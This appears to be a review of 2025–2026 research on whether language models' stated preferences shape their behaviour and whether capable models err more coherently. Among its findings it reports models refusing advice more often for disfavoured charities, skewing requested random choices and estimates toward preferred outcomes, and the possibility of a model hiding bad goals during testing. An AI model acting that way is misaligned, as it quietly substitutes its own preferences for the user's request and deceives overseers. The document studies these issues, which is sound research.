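*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models write better when good writing would bring about an outcome they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the 2025 procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. The outcomes were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. They ranked each model's preferences separately for each of these four subjects. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But many of these choices were easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or one.

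The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model did the same assignment twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other models, which did not see the promised outcomes, judged which text was better.

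The panel called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

This null result might only mean that the models can't vary the quality of their writing, or that the judges can't detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check. In the first, both prompts promised to fund care at a children's hospital, but one ended by urging the model to "produce the strongest essay you are capable of", or the equivalent for the other tasks. In the second, one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". In the third, one prompt promised to fund something harmful, such as research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, and the other mentioned no sponsor. The table shows the percentage of wins, excluding ties,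 for the prompt described first in each comparison.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Urged to try hard or not | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

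Urging the models to try hard had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and calling them world-class had a clear effect in 10. The preferred outcome had a clear effect in none, but this is limited evidence that it has no effect. Each combination averaged only about 138 decided comparisons, so the preferred side had to win roughly 64% of them to show a clear effect after correction for multiple tests. The overall average is more informative, because its interval makes a win rate above about 54% unlikely.

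The texts show the same pattern. The researchers tracked 59 features, such as length, rare words and depth of argument. Urging the models to try hard moved 88.1% of these in the direction the judges favoured. When the models preferred the outcome, 52.5% moved that way, which is about what chance would produce. If there is an effect, it is probably in grant abstracts, which were about five words longer when the model preferred the outcome. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

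### Could the models have cared anyway?

The effort instructions showed that the models could do better on the writing tasks, so the lack of effect there can't be explained by the models already doing their best. The researchers also compared texts written for preferred outcomes with the ordinary texts from the effort experiment, and the texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. They found no effect on maths and coding benchmarks either, but we can learn little from those results. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post presenting the study, telling models to try hard didn't improve their scores on those benchmarks, so they had no extra effort to give for a preferred outcome.

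The models may also not have believed that the prize was real. When a commenter on the post suggested this, the author replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. That only partly answers the objection, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons could react to the word without believing that any sponsor exists. The author also said that when the models reasoned before writing, two other models classified their reasoning as showing belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. This is better evidence that the models believed in the prize, and Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of preferred outcomes on essays even with reasoning turned on.

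The prompts also told the models not to mention the sponsor and, for essays, to "focus solely on the essay topic". A model that follows instructions well might therefore ignore the prize. A person who cared a great deal about pandas could do the same, but would probably still write a better essay when the prize would help pandas than when there was no prize.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found by questionnaires don't act as incentives, but the results for harmful outcomes suggest a narrower conclusion. The researchers chose these outcomes without reference to any model's ranking, though most models would presumably rank ethnic bioweapons at the bottom. If so, the models did write worse for an outcome they strongly disfavoured. The results for policies were similar. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gap in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, which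 the researchers attribute entirely to models writing worse for policies they ranked low. The models wrote no better for policies they ranked high than when the prompt specified no outcome.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models don't try harder for things they say they prefer, but it leaves open whether strong dislike makes them do worse. It also doesn't test for a trend with capability. None of the seven models showed a clear effect, so there was little effect to compare across capability levels, and the researchers left out the latest frontier models because of their cost.

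### Advice and refusals

Questionnaires are much better at predicting what a model recommends. For *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models compared pairs drawn from 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give the money to.

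The ranking from the first set of questions closely predicted the advice in the second, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. But the preference question was which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and a model that rates one charity as doing more good than another should recommend it. The result shows that models give the same judgment in two settings, which is a kind of coherence, but it doesn't show that they prefer the money to go to the better charity.

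More surprisingly, all five models refused more often when they ranked the two entities lower. In the main experiment, the researchers had prompted each model to begin with a statement of compliance, or had written that statement into its reply, to get usable answers. To measure refusals, they dropped this technique and counted how many times they had to ask before the model named one of the entities, up to 100 times.

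Some of these refusals may also be reasonable advice. If both charities are poor choices, a good adviser might decline to choose between them and suggest others, and the researchers did find some refusals of this kind. Pairs of low-ranked entities also produced more refusals than the entities' separate effects would predict, which fits this explanation. But the models' stated reasons also changed with the ranking. In three of the models, the share of refusals that called the donation a personal decision rose from 51–61% for the lowest-ranked quarter of entities to 96–99% for the highest-ranked quarter. A user who got a single refusal could not tell that the model's opinion of the charity had made it more likely.

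Slama and colleagues next tested whether the models would answer more accurately when a correct answer benefited an entity they ranked highly. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the model that the user would donate a $1,000 prize to a particular entity if the answer was right. The table shows how strongly each model's ranking correlated with its behaviour. A positive number means that the model gave more favourable advice, refused less often or answered more accurately for the entities it ranked higher.

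| Model | Recommending | Agreeing to advise | BoolQ accuracy | Agreeing to answer BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | – |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | – |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Models B and C were reliably more accurate for entities they ranked higher, but the effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its lowest-ranked entities to 89.5% for its highest-ranked. The correlations look large because each point averages thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise. Model D was slightly less accurate and refused to answer more often for entities it ranked higher, the opposite of what we would expect from its advice. Models A and B didn't refuse any BoolQ questions.

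The researchers also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They found no significant difference in results between the five entities each model liked most and the five it liked least. But 2,650 GAIA runs and 800 Cybench runs per model are too few to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. A larger effect, of several percentage points, is less likely, at least on GAIA.

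Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may overwhelm any preference about who benefits, or that the rankings may be learned associations with little effect on behaviour. They minimised the models' reasoning throughout, so the study can't show what models would do if they deliberated about the donation first. It also doesn't test whether the link between stated preferences and behaviour strengthens with capability.

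### Choices that should have been random

A model's preferences can affect its choices even when the user asks for a random choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a group of friends in Los Angeles asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. The correlation between GPT-5.5's ratings and how often it picked each activity was 0.82.

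The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 a tool that returned the time to a fraction of a second. The model often decided what the number meant after seeing it, though it could have set a rule in advance, such as taking the first option if the last digit was even. The correlation fell only to 0.53. With a coin-flipping tool, whose results have an obvious meaning, the correlation was 0.14.

This is better evidence of preferences affecting action than the donation advice, because the user had asked for something else. But the models may have been choosing what they thought was best for the friends. To check this, Betley and colleagues also had them rate each activity for the user's welfare. GPT-5.5's choices correlated with its preference ratings at 0.49 after controlling for the welfare ratings, and with its welfare ratings at 0.40 after controlling for preferences. Claude Opus 4.8's choices fitted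 the welfare ratings better (0.35, compared with 0.14 for preferences). The two sets of ratings are too similar to separate completely.

In another of their tests, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and promised to donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it didn't. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots, kept revising its assumptions, and settled on 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold for the good cause. Disbelief in promised donations therefore can't be a general explanation for Zhou and Ackerman's null result. The giraffe question differs from the test behind that result because the answer directly determines the outcome, and because the choice is between good and bad outcomes rather than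 more and less preferred ones.

An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to measuring effort. They told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts each model made before giving up. All the models tried more often for some recipients than for others. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could pick the recipient themselves. In 68% of those runs, Gemini was still trying when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. Both models made fewer attempts when the researchers assigned them the same recipients, so having a choice seems in itself to increase persistence.

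Models evidently persist longer for some beneficiaries than for others, which is some evidence against the view that they work equally hard whatever is at stake. However, 50 runs per condition is a small sample, and a model might also give up sooner because of something like unease about the recipient. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests aren't a fair benchmark for ranking models, partly because a model with weaker values will show less bias. The results therefore can't establish a trend with capability.

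### Values in principle and costs in practice

Many studies compare broad values, such as honesty or tradition, with choices between particular actions. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) built a set of 14,800 actions that express such values, covering 12 cultures and 11 social topics. They found substantial mismatches between the values models stated and the actions they chose, and the size of the mismatch varied by model and scenario. The paper's abstract doesn't report whether the mismatch changes with capability.

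*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) takes its situations from Reddit posts and has GPT and Qwen models write possible actions for each. The phrase "convergent morality and divergent action" in its subtitle is about agreement between models, not growth with capability. In both studies, the models mostly choose actions without having to carry them out, whereas in the experiments by Wang and colleagues they did have to carry them out. *Mind the Gap* warns that forced choice can also exaggerate the mismatch, because a model may have to choose between values it doesn't rank.

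Another approach is to ignore what a model says it values and work backwards from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model both how likely the possible facts are and what it would do, then find the costs that best explain its choices. Suppose a model has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. If M is the cost of missing the disease and N is the cost of treating a healthy patient, the model should treat when:

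p × M > (1 − p) × N

If the model starts treating at a probability of 20%, then M is four times N. A model that rates the two mistakes as equally bad when asked should start treating at 50%.

This method separates two reasons why a model might act against its stated values. The model may have different priorities from the ones it states, or it may have the stated priorities but misjudge the odds. A questionnaire about outcomes can't distinguish between these. The method fits costs to one model at a time, so finding a trend would mean repeating it on models of different capability and checking whether their stated and implied costs get closer as capability rises.

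### From choice tests to games

Decisions are harder to interpret when they depend on what someone else will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares preferences from standard choice tests with preferences inferred from three games. In the first, players decide how much to contribute to a public good that benefits everyone. In the second, they must together contribute enough to avoid the risk of a collective loss. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The models also took 15 established tests of economic preferences, most of which isolate one concern at a time, such as fairness or the environment.

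They describe each model's preferences with four concerns: its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They then estimate how well it turns those preferences into moves. In simplified form, the value of a move is:

value = immediate change in utility + δ × value of the best continuation

Here δ is between 0 and 1, and a player with a lower δ gives less weight to later rounds. Suppose a player who overfishes gains 10 units now and loses 15 later. If δ is 1, overfishing is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the player holds back. If δ is 0.5, it is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the player overfishes, even though both players would rank a healthy fishery above an empty one. The researchers also allow for players who sometimes look only one move ahead, repeat their last move out of habit, or choose at random.

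Preferences from the choice tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but a description fitted to one game helped predict moves in the other two. This suggests that the models have something like stable priorities in games, but the standard tests don't measure them well. Abels and colleagues also cite work by Yamin and colleagues as evidence that stated or elicited preferences don't always predict later behaviour.

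The models played under prompts that described 24 sets of priorities, such as strong concern for the environment. Their moves broadly reflected these priorities, with exceptions that varied by model and game. The stability across games could therefore come partly from following the same prompt each time, so it is weaker evidence of the preferences of a model with no such prompt. The researchers highlight differences between individual models and games, not between more and less capable models.

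### Does the link get stronger with capability?

The most direct evidence for a stronger link is still the 2025 study's free-text test, which used hypothetical questions. *Mind the Gap* found a clear link with capability under only one of its three answer formats. Neither study measured effort.

Slama and colleagues raise the question and leave it to future work. They think greater coherence might make models act on their preferences more, but larger models might equally have more coherent preferences without acting on them more.

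Greater capability could also strengthen or weaken the link between stated preferences and behavior. A model that plans better should act on its priorities more effectively, as the fishing example shows, even if the priorities stay the same. But better instruction-following should also help a model keep its preferences out of tasks where the user doesn't want them. When Betley and colleagues let models reason for longer, their supposedly random choices became less biased, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the highest reasoning setting. This is probably because the models complied better with the request for a random choice, not because their preferences were weaker. To measure how preferences affect action at different levels of capability, researchers would need tasks in which the user's instructions leave the decision to the model.

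## Do more capable models fail in more consistent ways?

The consistency of a model's mistakes is another test of its coherence. A capable model should fail in much the same way every time if it is pursuing the wrong goal, but in different ways if it loses track of what it is doing. According to the "hot mess" hypothesis, inconsistent failures become more common as intelligence rises. Researchers have found them mainly when models reason or act for longer, and the evidence that larger models are more prone to them is much weaker.

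### Ranking animals, people and companies

Machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hypothesis in an essay on the risks of superintelligence. Many arguments about those risks assume a very intelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest animals, have inconsistent goals and often undermine themselves.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both wrote a list and ranked the entries.

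Within each category (living things, institutions and machine learning models), the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The models also ranked as far less coherent than living things of similar intelligence, but comparisons across categories are doubtful. At least one participant ranked every institution above every individual person for lack of a better way to compare them.

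The survey measured participants' opinions about coherence, which varied widely, although they largely agreed about intelligence. The question defined coherence in several ways, including how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first definition because it does so little. Sohl-Dickstein himself made a similar point when he said that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that we don't understand.

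The choice of institutions could also have produced a false trend. In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter noted that both intelligence and coherence help an institution become well known. A list of well-known institutions therefore includes few with neither quality, which would make the two look negatively correlated even if they were unrelated among institutions in general.

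A less coherent system can also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring a system's usable capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has a usable capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has 30. One commenter observed that humans may be less coherent than amoebas, yet kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain.

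### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They had models attempt each task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, so it captures mistakes that recur on every attempt. Variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

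Suppose two models each try to fix a software bug 30 times, and ten automatic tests check every attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Model A always passes the same five tests and always fails the other five. Model B passes each test in half of its attempts. Both have an error of 0.5, but they have different kinds of error:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
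| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A high error-incoherence means little without the error rate, because it can come from a very reliable model. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. That value is 0.9 for a test the model passes 90% of the time and 0 for one it never passes.

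### Longer attempts, more scattered errors

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning turned on. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, 5,700 MMLU questions, 500 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about the models' attitudes to topics such as self-preservation. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those benchmarks includes sensitivity to context as well as randomness.

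In all the main experiments, Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. Coding problems that took more actions also had higher error-incoherence. But the detailed results for multiple-choice questions about attitudes leave out the question sets with no noticeable trend, so the pattern may be less universal there.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a smaller, opposite effect. It raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4.

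One commenter thought the link with difficulty was trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes but give no reason to expect more consistent misalignment. This objection treats bias as a measure of bad goals, but in these tasks bias also includes consistent mistakes from a lack of knowledge or skill. Both bias and variance grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster, which was not inevitable.

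*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better objection. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer chain can make a plausible case for more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. No experiment in the hot mess paper rules this out. But people who rely on long attempts would still get less consistent errors, whether the cause is the questions or the models.

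### Do larger models make more scattered errors?

To study model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. GPQA results were similar.

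The researchers repeated the analysis with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, which don't have a built-in reasoning mode. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence in Gemma 3 fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth.

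Error-incoherence can rise as models grow even if their answers don't vary more. Suppose that on hard questions a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3, while a large model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.2. Error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the large model makes fewer errors and its answers vary less. Qwen3 showed roughly this pattern on the hardest questions, where bias fell faster than variance as the models grew.

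The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a mathematical function's minimum. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably.

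RobertM objects that the smaller networks missed the minimum because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. This seems right, since all the networks learned from the same correct examples. The variance also differs from that in the main experiments, where it reflects differences between attempts at one question. Here, the networks always chose the most likely next symbol, so repeated runs from the same point would end in the same place, and the variance reflects differences between starting points.

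In reply to RobertM, one of the study's authors argued that two of the three comparisons, the survey and the artificial task, show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But the survey records opinions, and the artificial task uses tiny networks that can't read or write. The third comparison, which tests actual language models, gave mixed results and deserves the most weight. The researchers revised their blog post about the study after the criticism and now call the relationship "inconsistent".

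### Steady aims and reliable execution

RobertM also criticised the measure. A model that almost never fails could have an error-incoherence close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. The author replied that the study is about what the remaining failures look like, not how many there are. If most of them come from variance, an unintended goal is less likely to persist over time or across copies of a model. A co-author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

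Most of these errors have little to do with preferences. A model that gives three different wrong answers to a physics question could have the same aim each time, to answer correctly. Conversely, a model with cyclic preferences could carry out each of its choices without error.

A model that runs a town's budget might always decide to fund the library, but in 30% of its attempts forget a deadline, misread a price or send the money to the wrong account. Its failures would be scattered even though its preference was steady. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another post on LessWrong, separates cases like this from real faults in a model's values. Its author thinks that models often lose sight of important information during long tasks, and proposes repeating that information just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, its values were intact, but if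 it still fails after a chance to ask for more information, its values are probably at fault. The author expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long attempts, but hasn't tested this.

The questions about a model's own attitudes bear more directly on preferences. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical, but a model with a firm preference about disconnection shouldn't answer this way. For these questions, the researchers measured bias as deviation from the answer developers would want. A model that consistently objected to being disconnected would therefore have high bias and low error-incoherence, the pattern people worry about with misaligned goals.

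Low bias on such questions doesn't prove that a model is safe, though. RobertM argues that a model hiding a bad goal would look friendly during testing, so its few visible errors could be mostly variance. The author replies that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. But researchers would see that bias only if they tested the model in situations where it acted on the hidden goal.

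Varied behaviour can also be part of a good strategy. One commenter noted that the best way to play some games is to choose moves at random with fixed probabilities. A skilled player would do different things in identical situations while always trying to win. This doesn't affect the GPQA or MMLU results, because those questions have one correct answer, but it limits how far the measure applies to open-ended behaviour.

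### How both trends could be true

Preference cycles can become rarer while behaviour becomes less predictable, because a forced choice is a single short step and many tasks are long. Suppose an older model slips on 10% of steps and a newer one on 1%. By the earlier formula, their cycle rates are 9% and about 1%. Now suppose people give the newer model tasks of 100 steps, in which any slip ruins the result. It completes only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of them. The variance of its results is 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the older model on a one-step task. The newer model has a more consistent ranking and makes fewer slips per step, but its results vary more because its tasks are longer. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a slip. The better it is at correcting itself, the less its results will vary.

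The questionnaires also remove much of the variance before they measure coherence. The 2025 utility study, for instance, computes held-out accuracy from only the majority answer out of twenty. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on o4-mini, with 320 answers to each GPQA question. Averaging the probabilities from several answers left the bias unchanged and divided the variance by roughly the number of answers averaged. If a model has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.05, and error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file before trying again.

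The two literatures also test models under different conditions. The 2025 study required a one-letter answer with no reasoning, while the clearest increases in error-incoherence come from long reasoning and long series of actions. Reasoning sometimes makes a model's preferences more orderly, but errors tend to be more scattered when a model happens to reason for longer. To test whether consistency in aims and consistency in execution diverge as capability rises, researchers could give models of different sizes the same long tasks, let them choose what to pursue, and score the choice separately from the result.

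## Does coherence in these tests show goals that hold across contexts?

Questionnaires matter to AI safety mainly because of what they might reveal about a model's goals. Getting from consistent answers to general goals takes an argument with several steps:

1. A model's choices in a questionnaire fit a utility function.
2. The fit improves with general capability.
3. The best explanation is that the model contains one evaluative structure, such as a single ranking behind all its answers.
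4. That structure also guides what the model does in other contexts.
5. So more capable models have more general goals.

Mazeika and colleagues report evidence for premises 1 and 2 and suggest versions of 3 and 4. They write that utilities give models "an evaluative framework, or value system, to guide their actions".

Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A better fit means a model ranks things more consistently, whereas a more general goal applies in more situations. A chess engine scores positions very consistently, and its scores guide every move. A stronger engine may score positions better, but it still has no goals beyond the board. The argument also needs a premise that the evaluative structure applies in more contexts as capability rises, and a measure of fit can't show this.

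Premise 1 is well supported for fixed lists of very different outcomes, but models' choices become less orderly when researchers improve an option in small steps. The steps after premise 2 would be doubtful even if both premises always held.

### Is a utility function too easy to fit?

Ajayi and colleagues object that representations like a utility function "come cheap", citing *Duty and knowledge* (Isaacs, 2014). Isaacs's paper belongs to a debate in ethics. Seth Lazar, one of Ajayi's co-authors, discusses the paper in *Duty And Doubt* alongside other attempts to describe moral duties in terms of expected utility.

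A utility function can fit the choices of someone who follows a duty and still misdescribe their motives. Someone who never breaks a promise, whatever they would gain, acts as if a broken promise had an enormous negative utility, but they may not have the goal of keeping the number of broken promises low. Someone with that goal would break one promise to stop five other people from breaking theirs, while someone who follows a rule against breaking promises would refuse. A new utility function that counts only their own promises would fit the refusal too, so such functions seem too easy to construct for a good fit to reveal much about motives.

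Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, extends the objection to all behaviour. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can assign 1 to every history in which the system does what it actually does and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which perfectly fits a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. Since not all behaviour is goal-directed, Shah concludes that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals.

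*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic but replies that the important question is whether a utility function helps predict the system. The twitching creature's utility function doesn't help, because nobody could write it down without already knowing every twitch.

Questionnaire studies meet this stricter standard. The researchers fix the outcomes in advance, and the fitted function has to predict choices they left out of the fitting. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question could answer the 124,750 pairs in the 2025 questionnaire in 2^124,750 ways, or about 10^37,553. Only about 10^1,134 of these fit a ranking of the outcomes. GPT-4o's answers don't fit a ranking perfectly, but a model could not choose the higher-ranked outcome in 92% of held-out pairs by luck.

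The reply therefore defends premise 1, but it gives less support to the next step. A ranking of 500 outcomes is far more compact than a list of 124,750 answers. If the ranking predicts new answers, something orderly must be producing them, but it could be a motive, a rule or a body of knowledge. Ajayi and colleagues think current models have "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent values, meaning that the order in the models' answers comes from patterns in their training data.

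### Knowing what people value

The main rival explanation is that a model has learned what people commonly regard as better and reports it consistently. A guidebook that rates 500 hotels on a single scale is a useful comparison. Its ratings contain no cycles, and a utility function fitted to some of its comparisons would predict the rest. If early editions relied on careless inspectors, whose comparisons sometimes contradicted one another, and the publisher later hired better ones, the fit would improve as the guidebook became more accurate. There would even be one evaluative structure behind the ratings, although the guidebook has no goals of its own.

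So premises 1 to 3 can all be true of something without goals. If a person used the guide to choose a hotel, its ratings would guide action, but the goal would be the person's.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the view that language models, like libraries or printing presses, pass on content without creating any. On this view, even a sentence that nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from human text. A preference ranking that nobody has written down could inherit its values in the same way. But they also argue that this view has trouble with cases in which a model seems to refer to something new. Librarians, unlike libraries, have purposes of their own, such as wanting a reader to enjoy a book.

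Mazeika and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that someone could call the convergence of models' utilities a training-data bias, but reply that utilities have far more structure than simple biases and that a model can maximise them. The hotel guide also has this structure, so the reply depends on whether models maximise their utilities outside the questionnaire, which is premise 4.

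Choices that most people would reject are better evidence against the rival explanation. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. A model that only reported common opinion should not choose this way. But these estimates come from the same exchange-rate method as the results on nationality, which depended heavily on the wording and the answer options. The model may also have learned from fiction how a self-interested AI would choose, in which case its choices would reflect knowledge about a character rather than its own goals.

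Researchers could test the rival explanation by asking the model every question twice, once about which outcome it prefers and once about which outcome most people would prefer. If the model only reports common opinion, the two sets of answers should differ only by noise, but if it has preferences of its own, some differences should recur under new wordings.

The same data could help explain the trend with capability. Held-out accuracy has a correlation of 0.756 with MMLU scores. Suppose each of these also has a correlation of 0.85 with how well a model predicts people's choices. The correlation that remains after controlling for that knowledge is:

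(0.756 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.12

In that case, almost all of the trend would come from models knowing better what people want. The 0.85 is invented, but researchers could measure the real figures by comparing models' predictions with survey results.

### What do linear probes add?

Linear probes can find information about value in a network's activations without showing that the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys philosophical theories of mental representation, which differ on whether representation requires such use. Some theories require an internal state to carry information about the world, as smoke does about fire. Others also require the state to affect what the system does.

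Their main example of probing is a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes of its activations could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network evidently represents the board, but it learned to continue lists of moves, not to win. A similar network trained on games between weak players might represent which side was ahead and still choose a losing move, because it would have learned to predict weak players' moves.

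Mazeika and colleagues compare their probe results to utility signals in the brains of other species. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because animals in such experiments usually choose between rewards they will actually receive, while the language models only read descriptions of outcomes involving things like kayaks and asteroids.

Experiments that alter activations are more informative. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models' outputs depend on their internal representations, and Gilg and colleagues showed this for representations of value by steering Gemma 3 27B. However, the activations shared by the model's characters seem to work more like a rating scale, on which each character rates things differently, than like the single ranking that the argument needs.

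Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss theories on which a state represents something only if a process like natural selection produced it, and they argue that training is such a process. If what a state represents depends on what training selected it for, then whether it is knowledge of values or a value the model holds may depend on the stage of training. Pre-training rewards the prediction of human text, so a state that developed then would most naturally represent what writers value. Post-training rewards the model's own answers, and could turn some of that knowledge into something more like a preference. Comparing probes before and after post-training wouldn't be enough to show this change, because the information could stay the same while its effect on behaviour changed.

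### Could preference be nothing more than a pattern of choice?

Some philosophers would say that a model has preferences if its behaviour fits the right pattern, and that no further fact is needed. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. For Dennett, a system wants certain things if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it wants them and acts sensibly to get them. Davidson emphasised that an interpreter has to find a largely rational pattern in a person's words and actions taken together. Many decision theorists hold a related view of utility, on which the utility function only summarises an agent's preferences.

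For an interpretationist, it doesn't matter whether one structure or a thousand separate habits produce a model's choices, so premise 3 is unnecessary. Premise 4 still matters, because interpretationism is about behaviour as a whole, and a questionnaire samples very little of it. If a model always chooses to save 1,000 people, we can predict its answers by assuming it wants them to live. The same assumption implies that the model will try harder when their lives depend on its work, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of this. The hotel guide has no behaviour besides its ratings, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing to our predictions.

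The opposing view is that a desire is an internal state that combines with beliefs to produce plans and keeps the agent working towards the desired outcome when the first plan fails. On this view, even a perfectly coherent pattern of choices is only evidence of a preference.

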